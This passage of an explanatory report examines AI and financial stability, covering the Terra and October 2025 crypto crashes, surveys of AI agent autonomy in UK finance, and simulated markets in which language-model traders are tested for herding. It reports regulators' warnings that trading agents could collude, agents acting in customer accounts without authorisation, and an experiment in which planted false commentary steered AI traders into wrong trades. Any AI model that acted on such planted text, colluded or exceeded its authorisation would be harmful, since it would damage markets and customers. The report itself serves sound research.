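Most UST was on deposit with Anchor, a lending program that paid almost 20% interest. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) traces the withdrawals using blockchain records. A few large holders changed their positions on 7 May. Other large holders could see these transactions on the public ledger and soon followed. Wealthier and more sophisticated investors left first and lost much less than poorer ones. Liu and colleagues point to growing doubts about whether the system could last, and think concentrated manipulation by an outsider was unlikely to be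 the cause.

The foundation behind Terra spent almost all of its roughly $3 billion bitcoin reserve trying to defend the price of TerraUSD. Within about a week, the number of Luna tokens rose from around 350 million to 6.5 trillion, and both TerraUSD and Luna became almost worthless. Liu and colleagues put the loss at $50 billion in three days.

The run on Terra partly supports Danielsson and Uthemann's model of runs. Investors could see each other leave, and that made the run faster. The model also predicts that with accurate information everyone leaves at almost the same moment, which didn't happen. Uhlig (2022) estimates in *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* that most holders didn't exchange their UST until the system was quite likely to stop redemptions. Public data did not help people who weren't watching or couldn't interpret it.

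Terra's collapse is also the case closest to Harari's idea of a product nobody understands. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system was so complex that even insiders had difficulty seeing the risk build. Yet the basic flaw was fairly simple, and critics had described it before the crash. Deception also played a part. When UST slipped below $1 in May 2021 and then recovered, Terra's founder, Do Kwon, told the public that the program had restored the price. In fact, a trading firm had secretly bought large amounts of UST, so investors who took the recovery as a successful test of the software were misled. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025.

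Terra's collapse spread widely within crypto. Liu and colleagues list the lender Celsius and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital among the firms that failed in the chain reaction. It is hard to find any effect outside crypto. Janet Yellen, then the US treasury secretary, told Congress that week that stablecoins were not yet large enough to threaten financial stability. The clearest damage to a bank came months later, mainly from the failure of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022. Crypto firms then withdrew about $8 billion from Silvergate, a small Californian bank specialising in crypto clients, and it closed the following year.

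### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Many crypto traders use futures contracts with high leverage. If a trader deposits $1,000 to bet on $10,000 of bitcoin, a fall of close to 10% uses up nearly all of the deposit, and the exchange's software sells the position immediately, without contacting the trader. A fire sale can therefore continue without anyone deciding to sell.

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods shortly before 5 p.m. New York time. Stock markets had closed, but crypto trades around the clock. Bitcoin, which had cost about $122,000 that morning, dropped below $105,000, and some smaller tokens lost more than half their value within minutes. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of automatic liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

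The $19 billion is the size of the liquidated positions, not the amount traders lost. If traders had borrowed 90% of the money on average, their deposits would have been about $1.9 billion. CoinGlass's count was probably incomplete, because some exchanges did not publish all their liquidations.

Two features of the software made things worse. First, some exchanges could not find enough buyers for the positions they were liquidating, so their programs closed other customers' profitable bets to balance the books. A trader who owned a token and had bet against it as insurance could suddenly lose that protection while still holding the token. Second, Binance, the largest exchange, valued customers' collateral using prices from its own market, where a token called USDe briefly fell to about 65 cents while staying close to $1 elsewhere. Binance's software then liquidated customers whose collateral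 was still worth nearly its full value. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation for losses involving USDe and two other tokens.

The crash again had little effect outside crypto. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% that Friday, but this was in response to an earlier tariff threat and came before the worst of the crypto crash. It rose 1.6% on Monday. Bitcoin recovered part of its loss over the weekend but had not returned to Friday morning's price by the end of the year. Bad news started the fall, and within minutes the software was forcing sales, at a time when many buyers had gone home for the weekend.

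### How investigators could tell that AI was responsible

The SEC's findings would hardly have changed if an AI system had written Knight's new code, because that code worked. The failure came from old code that nobody had removed, a server that nobody had checked and a limit that didn't stop any orders. AI could make such failures more common by letting firms change their software more often than people can review it. It could also make them rarer, since software is well suited to finding unused code and comparing the code on eight servers. A loss is evidence against AI-written code only if someone shows that an AI wrote the faulty part and that the fault, rather than missing checks, caused the loss.

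It would be harder still to attribute a whole market crash to AI agents. The regulators released their findings on the Flash Crash on 30 September 2010, almost five months after it happened (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), and took almost five years to charge Sarao. Researchers still disagree about the causes, even though they have a record of every order. Investigators can see from such records what each account did, but not why, or whether it was run by a learning system or a fixed rule. An AI agent might also behave differently if they ran it again. Unless firms keep a copy of the system, its instructions and the data it was using, investigators could reconstruct a crash to the millisecond and still not know whether AI caused it.

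### Why the damage stayed limited

In each case, the trouble came from a combination that nobody had tested, and testing each program separately would not have revealed it. Selling 9% of volume is a sensible rule unless fast traders are inflating the volume. A token's price on one exchange is a reasonable measure of its value until that exchange runs out of buyers. The software acted in seconds or minutes, so potential buyers had little time to work out whether the low prices were a bargain or a sign of a real problem.

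These events were small compared with the economy. Terra's $50 billion was by far the largest lasting loss, at about 0.2% of a year's American output. The credit losses forecast in April 2008 were about 6% of output. Most of Terra's losses fell on people who had bought the tokens, and few banks had lent against the tokens.

Leverage largely explains who recovered. A pension fund that owned shares outright during the Flash Crash could do nothing for half an hour and lose almost nothing from the plunge. A leveraged crypto trader in October 2025 could be right that prices would rebound and still lose everything, because the software had already sold the position. Knight could not wait for a rebound either, because it could not afford to keep its $6.65 billion of positions. Waiting would not have helped Terra's investors, because the two tokens had mainly supported each other.

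Timing also mattered, because the Flash Crash was over by about 3 p.m., an hour before the stock market closed. Clearing houses and lenders use closing prices to calculate how much cash leveraged traders owe them. If the low had come at 4 p.m., they would have demanded cash that evening based on prices that made no sense, and some firms might have had to sell in other markets overnight to raise it.

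## Observation: how algorithms and AI are used in markets now, and with what effect

Accounts of crashes describe automated trading on its worst days because regulators investigate those days. Economists who have also studied ordinary days have mostly found that algorithmic trading, in which a program decides when, what or how much to buy or sell, makes shares cheaper to trade. Most of the programs they studied followed rules that people had written. So far, few financial firms let AI agents trade on their own, and officials consider cyber attacks and the debt that pays for AI more immediate dangers.

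### Trading costs on ordinary days

Algorithms tend to trade shares that are already cheap to trade, so simply comparing heavily automated shares with others would make algorithms look better than they are. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, 2011) avoids this problem by studying a software change at the New York Stock Exchange. Staff had been updating the best available prices by hand. In 2003 the exchange began to publish them automatically, starting with a few shares in January and reaching the last ones in May. The change helped algorithms much more than people, since a delay of a few seconds matters little to a person. For about four months, the economists could compare shares on the new system with shares still on the old one.

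The researchers measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages, such as new and cancelled orders, relative to the value of shares traded. They measured trading cost mainly as the gap between the price an investor gets and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. If the midpoint is $50 and an investor pays $50.02, the cost is 2 cents a share. When a large company's shares moved to the new system, algorithmic trading increased and this cost fell. There was no clear effect for small companies.

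Costs fell because dealers lost less money to better-informed traders. A dealer who offers to sell at $50.02 loses 8 cents a share if good news makes the share worth $50.10 and someone buys before the dealer raises the price. A program that reacts faster has fewer such losses, so it can charge less. But fewer shares were on offer at the best price after the change, so large orders probably gained less than small ones. Markets were also fairly calm in this period, and Hendershott and his co-authors left open whether the benefits would last in turbulent or falling markets.

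Competition over speed can also raise the cost of trading. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) uses London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade. The records show races, in which several firms try to trade at an outdated price and only the fastest succeeds. Races occurred about once a minute in each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, and made up about a fifth of trading. The paper estimates that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, so how fast the whole market reacts depends on very few companies.

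### Extreme price moves

*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, by Jonathan Brogaard and five colleagues (2018), found that the fastest traders, known as high-frequency traders, on average dampened sharp price moves. The researchers divided trading in 40 large shares on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009 into ten-second intervals and picked out the 0.1% with the largest price changes, about 45,000 in all. In these intervals, high-frequency traders on average bought from people rushing to sell and sold to people rushing to buy. The researchers found little evidence that high-frequency traders had caused the moves.

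When several shares jumped at the same time, however, high-frequency traders took more liquidity from the market than they supplied, which added to the pressure on prices. One likely reason is that a firm's total risk is much higher when its positions all lose money together. Suppose a firm holds one unit of risk in each of 40 shares. If the prices move independently, its total risk is the square root of 40, or about 6.3 units. If they all move together, it is 40 units. A firm with a limit of 10 units could hold all 40 positions in the first case but only 10 in the second.

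The sample includes the worst months of the financial crisis, so it is not limited to calm markets as the New York study was. The sample's main weakness is that Nasdaq decided which firms counted as high-frequency traders and left out the trading desks of large banks. Most of the 45,000 price moves were also far smaller than a crash.

### Better on most days, fragile on the worst

Fast traders can offer good prices because they can change them instantly, but the same speed lets them withdraw instantly. On an ordinary day, investors benefit from the good prices and rarely notice the risk of withdrawal. Human dealers also withdrew under pressure, as in October 1987, when some stopped answering their telephones.

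Average results can therefore be good even if the worst days are bad. Suppose a pension fund trades $10 million of shares a day and algorithms save it 0.05%, or $5,000. Over 249 days it saves about $1.2 million. On the 250th day it sells during a plunge, at a price 9% too low, and loses $900,000, but it is still better off over the year. A fund with leverage of 12 that had to sell everything at that price would lose 108% of its own money and become insolvent, however much it had saved earlier.

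This is why the favourable studies and the reports on the Flash Crash can both be right. For the same reason, the studies provide little evidence about Harari's scenario, which depends on the worst days. Brogaard and his colleagues had tens of thousands of ten-second price jumps to analyse, whereas the American stock market has had only a handful of days like 6 May 2010.

### How much of this trading uses AI

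In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that AI had featured in more than half of patent applications related to algorithmic trading every year since 2020, up from 19% in 2017. A patent shows a firm's interest in a method, but the firm may never use it. The Fund also found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Such frequent trading could add to a fire sale if many of the AI-run funds reacted to the same news, but these funds were a tiny part of the market.

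The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, found similarly low numbers, reporting in February 2025 that 145 of about 44,000 investment funds promoted their use of AI in choosing investments. This count misses funds that use AI without promoting it and includes any that exaggerate their use.

### The authority that firms give to AI agents

More recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

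| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for some actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

A firm can use several kinds of agent, so the groups overlap. The most common agents helped with office work and programming. At most 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments.

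JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times story of 13 November.

Even if the 105 firms surveyed had been a random sample of the industry, two out of 105 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 7%. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to sound careful, and managers may not know about every tool their staff use.

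A more serious problem is that the survey counts firms, not how much they trade. In the days before the Flash Crash, 16 accounts made about a third of all E-mini trades. If a firm as active as one of these gave an AI agent control of its trading, the percentages in the table would barely change.

AI can make firms act alike even if they give it no authority. If analysts at ten banks ask the same AI model about the same news and get similar answers, all ten may recommend selling, even though a person approves every sale. Something similar happened before 2008, when investors around the world relied on the same few agencies' ratings of CDOs. The 80% of firms that use agents to support decisions may therefore matter more for herding than the 2% that give them broad autonomy. How much they matter depends on how many of those agents influence investment decisions, which the headline figures don't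 show.

Surveys that use a looser definition of autonomy produce much higher numbers. Banking Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That means about 58% of all the firms had given agents autonomy, nearly thirty times the British figure for broad autonomy. It could explain most of the gap if the Alliance counted agents that act within fixed rules, which 46% of the British firms had deployed.

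### Reliance on outside suppliers

In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, as 凤凰网 reports.

Most firms therefore already depend on important software that they do not fully understand, which is the first step of Harari's scenario. But a bank may classify a system as important because it detects fraud or runs customer accounts. Operations and information technology had the largest share of AI systems, at about 31%. Poorly understood software that prices assets or manages leverage would be much closer to what Harari described, but the published percentages do not separate it from other software.

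Firms also share the computers that run AI. DIGIT reports that three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. That figure counts contracts, not the amount of work done, but it suggests that a failure at one of the three would affect many financial firms at once.

The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators warned against reading too much into trends because the firms that respond change from one survey to the next.

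### Agents that act for customers

Ordinary customers may give AI agents control of money sooner than trading firms do. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA to prepare trials for retail customers. The article describes how such agents might move idle cash into accounts that pay more interest or adjust a customer's investments when markets move.

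This is useful for an individual customer. Moving £10,000 from a bank that pays 1% to one that pays 4% earns an extra £300 a year. But banks lend on the assumption that many people won't bother to switch. If thousands of agents move deposits on the same morning in response to the same rate difference, a bank could lose a large part of its funding before its managers have met to discuss it.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made this argument on 16 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said that agents might also react to early signs of trouble at a bank. Major banks had reported agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some institutions have responded by restricting third parties'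 automated access to accounts.

This danger fits Danielsson and Uthemann's model better than Harari's scenario. A savings account is about the simplest product in finance, and the agents would be doing exactly what their owners wanted. In the model, faster exits make a run more likely only if some people would otherwise have been too slow to withdraw their money. That describes most savers fairly well, although the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank showed that large depositors, who have a lot to lose, can already move very quickly.

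### What officials have concluded

Officials broadly agree that AI agents do not yet control enough trading to threaten the financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, judged in November 2026 that firms made only limited use of agents in systemically important functions. It also said that agents could amplify volatility and speed up withdrawals even if they all worked as intended, according to Business Quarter. Barr said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, to trade autonomously.

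Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave some of the evidence for this view at a conference in June. She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Her source was a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, so this evidence also comes largely from the firms themselves.

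She warned that it could change quickly. She cited estimates that the length of the software tasks the best AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 (a little over threefold a year) and about every four months in 2024 (eightfold a year). Firms don't hand over authority at the same rate, since they also have to consider their legal liability and reputation, but a survey of what they allow could still be out of date within a year.

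Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has been warning about AI traders for longer than most officials. In 2024 he said they could make markets more efficient in good times but "increasingly brittle and highly correlated" (Pound Sterling Live, *Unstoppable in a Crisis*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

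These statements are compatible because the reassuring ones are about present use and the alarming ones are about what might happen if use grows. The warnings depend heavily on the assumption that agents from different firms will behave alike. Barr and Danielsson both expect this because traders may rely on a few models with overlapping training data. Their argument is sensible, but the Bank is still studying what makes agents herd, using simulated markets in a project called Logos.

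### Cyber attacks

Breeden called the growing ability of AI agents to carry out cyber attacks her "most proximate financial stability concern". Firms in the British survey named cyber risk as the most significant systemic concern from widespread AI. DIGIT reports that 57% rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related attacks as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years.

AI can find flaws in software faster than people can, which helps both attackers and defenders. But defenders have to install the fixes everywhere, including at suppliers and in the energy and telecoms networks that banks depend on. Once a company publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Rushing out fixes is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows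 computers around the world.

Breeden noted that freely available models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that people can break their safeguards. Defenders may therefore have less than a year from when a new hacking ability first appears until almost anyone can use it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the international Financial Stability Board, gave a similar warning to the G20 group of large economies in August. He said the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders", according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*.

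A cyber attack could skip most of the steps in Harari's scenario and stop payments directly, without anyone having bought an opaque product or borrowed to hold it. The economic damage would depend mainly on how long the outage lasted and whether the records survived. If a bank's systems are down for two days but its records are intact, its customers still own the same money, and emergency loans can cover late payments. If attackers have altered or destroyed the records, nobody can be sure who owns what, and lenders may stop trusting even banks that escaped the attack. The CrowdStrike failure disrupted systems but left records intact, and it did not lead to a financial crisis.

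### AI share prices and debt

Officials also stress that a loss of confidence in AI as an investment could cause a crisis. Bailey said in November that AI investment could threaten financial stability if markets had overestimated returns, profits arrived late or the public lost trust in the technology, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

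Such a loss would do more harm if borrowed money had paid for the investment. In April the Financial Policy Committee found that large technology companies had so far funded most AI infrastructure from their own cash flows and by issuing shares, but that debt was growing rapidly. By November, bond sales by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, were on course to exceed $305 billion for the year, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

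The sum is about 1% of a year's American output, compared with about 6% for the credit losses that the International Monetary Fund forecast in April 2008. Even that comparison overstates the danger from these bonds, because the 2008 figure was for losses, and most hyperscalers are highly profitable and would probably repay most of what they owe. But the sum covers only one year's bonds and leaves out bank loans and private credit (lending by investment funds), which are harder to see.

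In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Financial Policy Committee called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular if, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company then does worse than expected, the chip maker loses sales and its investment loses value. These deals are closer to the CDOs in Harari's comparison than anything in the surveys of AI agents, since investors may not know who will bear the losses. However, people are designing the deals, and AI is only what the deals finance.

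Boris Vujčić, the vice president of the European Central Bank, said that if expectations about AI changed, investment funds holding AI assets could lose money, face withdrawals and have to sell, EconoTimes reports. The selling would do the most damage if the funds had borrowed or had concentrated their money in a few companies. Barr compared the borrowing to the boom in telecoms investment in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The recession after that boom was mild, unlike the one that began when highly leveraged banks lost money on mortgages in 2007–08. Who holds AI companies' debt may therefore matter more than how far their share prices fall.

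The *Financial Stability Report* also describes how hedge funds have borrowed heavily to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. When some of them cut their borrowing in autumn 2026, their sales helped push up the interest rate on French government debt. The effect on other countries' bonds was limited, and the market for British government bonds kept working well.

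## Experiments: do AI traders act alike?

Economists have used simulated markets to test whether AI agents at different firms would make the same trades, because too few firms let AI agents trade to test this in real markets. The traders in these experiments are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They mostly act alike when they read the same information and it points to one answer, but they agree less when the right choice depends on guessing what others will do.

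### A risk that more traders cannot remove

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) divide each trade into a part that corrects the price and a remainder. The correcting part is proportional to the gap between the asset's true value and its market price. Suppose a share is worth $120 but costs $100, and a trader usually buys half a share for every dollar of gap. If the trader buys 13 shares, 10 are the correcting part and 3 are the remainder.

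A remainder may be a sensible response to a trend or to a limit on how much the trader can hold. For the market as a whole, it matters more whether the remainders are related. One trader buying three shares too many offsets another buying three too few, but if everyone buys three too many, the price moves away from the true value however many traders there are.

Let s² be the variance of one trader's remainder, a measure of how widely it varies, and let r be the average correlation between two traders' remainders. For N traders, the variance of the average remainder is:

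variance = (1 − r)s²/N + r s²

The first term shrinks as traders join. The second doesn't contain N, so it sets a floor. The table uses s² = 0.02.

| Number of traders | Variance if r = 0.5 | Variance if the remainders are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.01001 | 0.00002 |

With r = 0.5, a thousand traders are only about as diverse as two independent ones. The typical size of their average push on the price, given by the square root of the variance, is about 0.1, more than twenty times the 0.0045 for a thousand independent traders. A shared flaw has the same effect in Nagaraj and Lee's theory, but Ross and colleagues also measured the correlation.

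### Do better models trade more alike?

In the first of three experiments, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They asked each model about each scenario five times and averaged the answers. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and would fall no lower than 0.010 for a large group, so about half of the risk would remain however many models traded.

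The remainders of more capable models were also more strongly correlated. Capability here means scores on general tests, which don't measure trading skill. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

The evidence for both findings is weaker than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out a company effect.

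A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a higher floor. Suppose two weak models share a variance of 0.01 and each adds random variance of 0.03. Their correlation is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. If better models add random variance of only 0.01, the correlation rises to 0.5, but the floor is still 0.01. Ross and colleagues show that better models are more alike, and they acknowledge that the floor depends on both the correlation and the total variance. But they report only one floor, for all seven models together, so their results don't show that better models leave more risk behind.

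Other studies also find that language models behave similarly. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. That would correspond to a correlation of nearly 0.7 in the formula above.

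### Better prices, until everyone reads the same false news

In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues put language models into a market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. The researchers tested two Claude models and one Gemini model separately, with five runs for each condition.

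As AI traders replaced random ones, prices moved closer to the true value with all three models. The AI traders' similar behavior helped here because their judgments were correct. When every trader was an AI, the average error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable on general tests, but it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between price and true value, so prices adjusted more slowly.

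But random traders are easy to beat, and the AI traders received an estimate of the true value. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) used a harder standard. It compared AI traders with people in a market where buyers and sellers post offers. Prices settled less reliably at the level where supply meets demand in the AI markets than in the human markets, and results differed considerably between model families.

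In the third experiment, every AI trader read eight pieces of commentary in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and mixed. In the other, all eight falsely claimed that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. If the true value was 120, a trader who believed this would value the asset at about 92 to 96, so it would sell at a price of 100 when it should have bought.

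With the false commentary, errors grew as the share of AI traders rose. When all the traders were AI, the errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. With the mixed commentary, every AI order pushed the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

The false commentary told the traders which way to adjust, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. People who believed the same claims would have made the same error, and the experiment had no human group to show whether people would have been more sceptical. Each condition had only three runs. The traders could not borrow, so their errors could not bankrupt a leveraged fund or start a fire sale. The result is still relevant to real markets because many firms could give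 their AI systems the same news feed.

### Would a mix of models help?

Each of these simulated markets contained only one AI model at a time. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues work out how a mixture of models would behave by dividing the remainder into three parts: one common to a model family, one from information or circumstances that all traders share, and one specific to each trader.

If these parts have variances of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.01, the floor with a single family is 0.01. With many families in equal numbers, the first part averages out and the floor drops to 0.005. It can't fall further because traders with different models still read the same news.

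The main circumstance the AI traders shared in the simulation was that they all started with the same cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at about the same time. This is partly an artefact of the design, but real funds can also hold similar positions, as they did in August 2007.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulated AI wealth managers that checked their risk using shared data and risk models. Making the automated rules less synchronised reduced market-wide selling, but using AI from several providers did not. If ten firms have different AI models but must all sell when volatility passes the same level, they will still sell together.

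Similarity also hurts the traders themselves. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this with a game in which 11 AI players repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. A single copy of the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a small and uncertain advantage over ten copies of a weaker one. The advantage disappeared with two or three strong copies, and six strong copies did worse than the weaker model.

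Their theory explains why. Suppose weaker players pick a predictable side 60% of the time and strong players pick the opposite side 80% of the time. The weaker players then lean one way by 20 percentage points, and the strong players lean the other way by 60. In a large group, these leans cancel out when 20/(20 + 60), or a quarter, of the players are strong. If the share is higher, the side strong players prefer becomes the crowded one. Chong and colleagues call their experiment a pilot. If the pattern holds in markets, firms would have some reason to use a different model from their competitors, but only after the best one had become too popular.

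### Language models that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025) report a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. The two Federal Reserve economists reran a 2009 experiment with language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades, the current price, and a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. A trader herds by ignoring the signal and copying the majority of earlier trades.

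The AI traders did not herd in either of the experiment's two main versions. In the first, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so following one's own signal was always best. The AI traders did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second, the price adjusted too slowly, so copying others could be profitable. The AI traders followed their own signals 97% of the time and the professionals 51%.

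These figures are averages over four models. Hansen and Lee (2026) later reported the results for each model. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, but Nova Pro followed it in only 38% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37%, less often than the professionals. These last two mostly traded when they received one signal and did nothing when they received the other, which is a milder failure than herding.

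The AI traders ignored the crowd partly because they overlooked useful information. In one case, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. A trader with a bad signal should have valued the asset at 83, because the purchases suggested that others had received good signals. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

In the second version, herding was the most profitable choice in 37% of decisions, but the AI traders never herded in those cases. Hansen and Lee then told them when herding would be profitable. They herded in 47% of decisions, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its AI for profit might therefore remove the tendency to avoid herding that made these results reassuring.

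Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, and their findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee's AI traders acted differently because each received a separate signal. In the second version, three of the four models followed the signal every time, so copies of any one of those models would have made the same trade if given the same signal. If a single news feed replaced the private signals, this consistency would make the traders act together.

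One variation produced a shared error of this kind. Hansen and Lee used red signals for good news and green for bad. The instructions explained this clearly, but Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong. Claude 3.7 was almost unaffected, which suggests that better models may avoid this mistake. All four models are now far behind the best available, and Hansen and Lee warn that their findings may not apply to later ones.

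### Two kinds of AI investor in a run

Many trading systems learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In *Ex Machina*, a May 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compare such systems with language models in a simulated run on an investment fund.

The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can leave early. Anyone who leaves receives 1. Staying pays more if the economy is strong, but each early exit leaves less for those who stay, because the fund must sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1. The strength of the economy ranges from 0 to 1. Leaving is always best below 0.5, and staying is always best above 0.77. Between those values, the best choice depends on what others do, as in Danielsson and Uthemann's run-or-stay model. At 0.6, for example, an investor who stays earns 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 others leave, and 0.79 if 29 do.

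The trial-and-error investors used a simple method called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each choice pays. They coordinated well at first, all leaving when the economy's strength was below about 0.56 and all staying otherwise. Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default, so that staying paid either a high return or nothing, with the same average as before. That shouldn't matter to investors who care only about the average, but the trial-and-error investors left even when the economy's strength was well above 0.77.

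Psychologists call the cause the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself once and then avoided cold stoves too. After each round, the program updates its estimate of what its choice is worth, giving the old estimate a weight of nine-tenths and the latest result one-tenth. Suppose the strength is 0.8, so staying is worth 1.6 on average and the fund defaults a fifth of the time. Five defaults in a row would cut an accurate estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The chance of defaults in any given five rounds in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but the program trains for 500,000 rounds. Once its estimate for staying falls below 1, it rarely tries staying again, so it seldom gets the results that would correct the estimate.

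The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same four economists, calls the outcome "lose-lose" because the investors harm themselves by leaving. But when the loss was smaller, with investors in a failed fund getting back 0.75 instead of nothing, the needless runs at strengths above 0.77 disappeared within the training period.

The language-model investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1. They calculated the average return, so the default risk barely affected them. But some left and others stayed between 0.5 and 0.77, even though they had identical instructions. Their written reasoning shows that some expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave, and some assumed both were equally likely. Copies of one model therefore don't always act alike, but the result is hard to predict.

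When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy's strength, the copies no longer disagreed about what others would do. They left if their estimate was below a cutoff close to the one in economic theory. This supports the way Danielsson and Uthemann model AI investors. But the copies explicitly used that theory in their reasoning, and a real crisis will not resemble a textbook problem so closely. Anand and colleagues also found that fewer copies left when the instructions did not mention funds or money.

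Fu and colleagues found much less stability. Their simulated bank failed in 77% of runs, and a simulated borrower whose eight lenders could demand repayment or wait defaulted in 83%. One likely reason for the difference from the ECB result is that their agents decided repeatedly and could see the bank or borrower weakening. Another is that each agent stated a probability of leaving, which the computer then used to pick the outcome at random. A depositor with a 5% chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, so even mild caution could make the bank fail.

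### Project Logos

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market. The project will compare language models acting as portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

The project will examine how the AI managers interpret information, divide their money between investments and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. Sarah Breeden told British lawmakers in April that the Bank of England's work with other countries on AI trading agents would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*.

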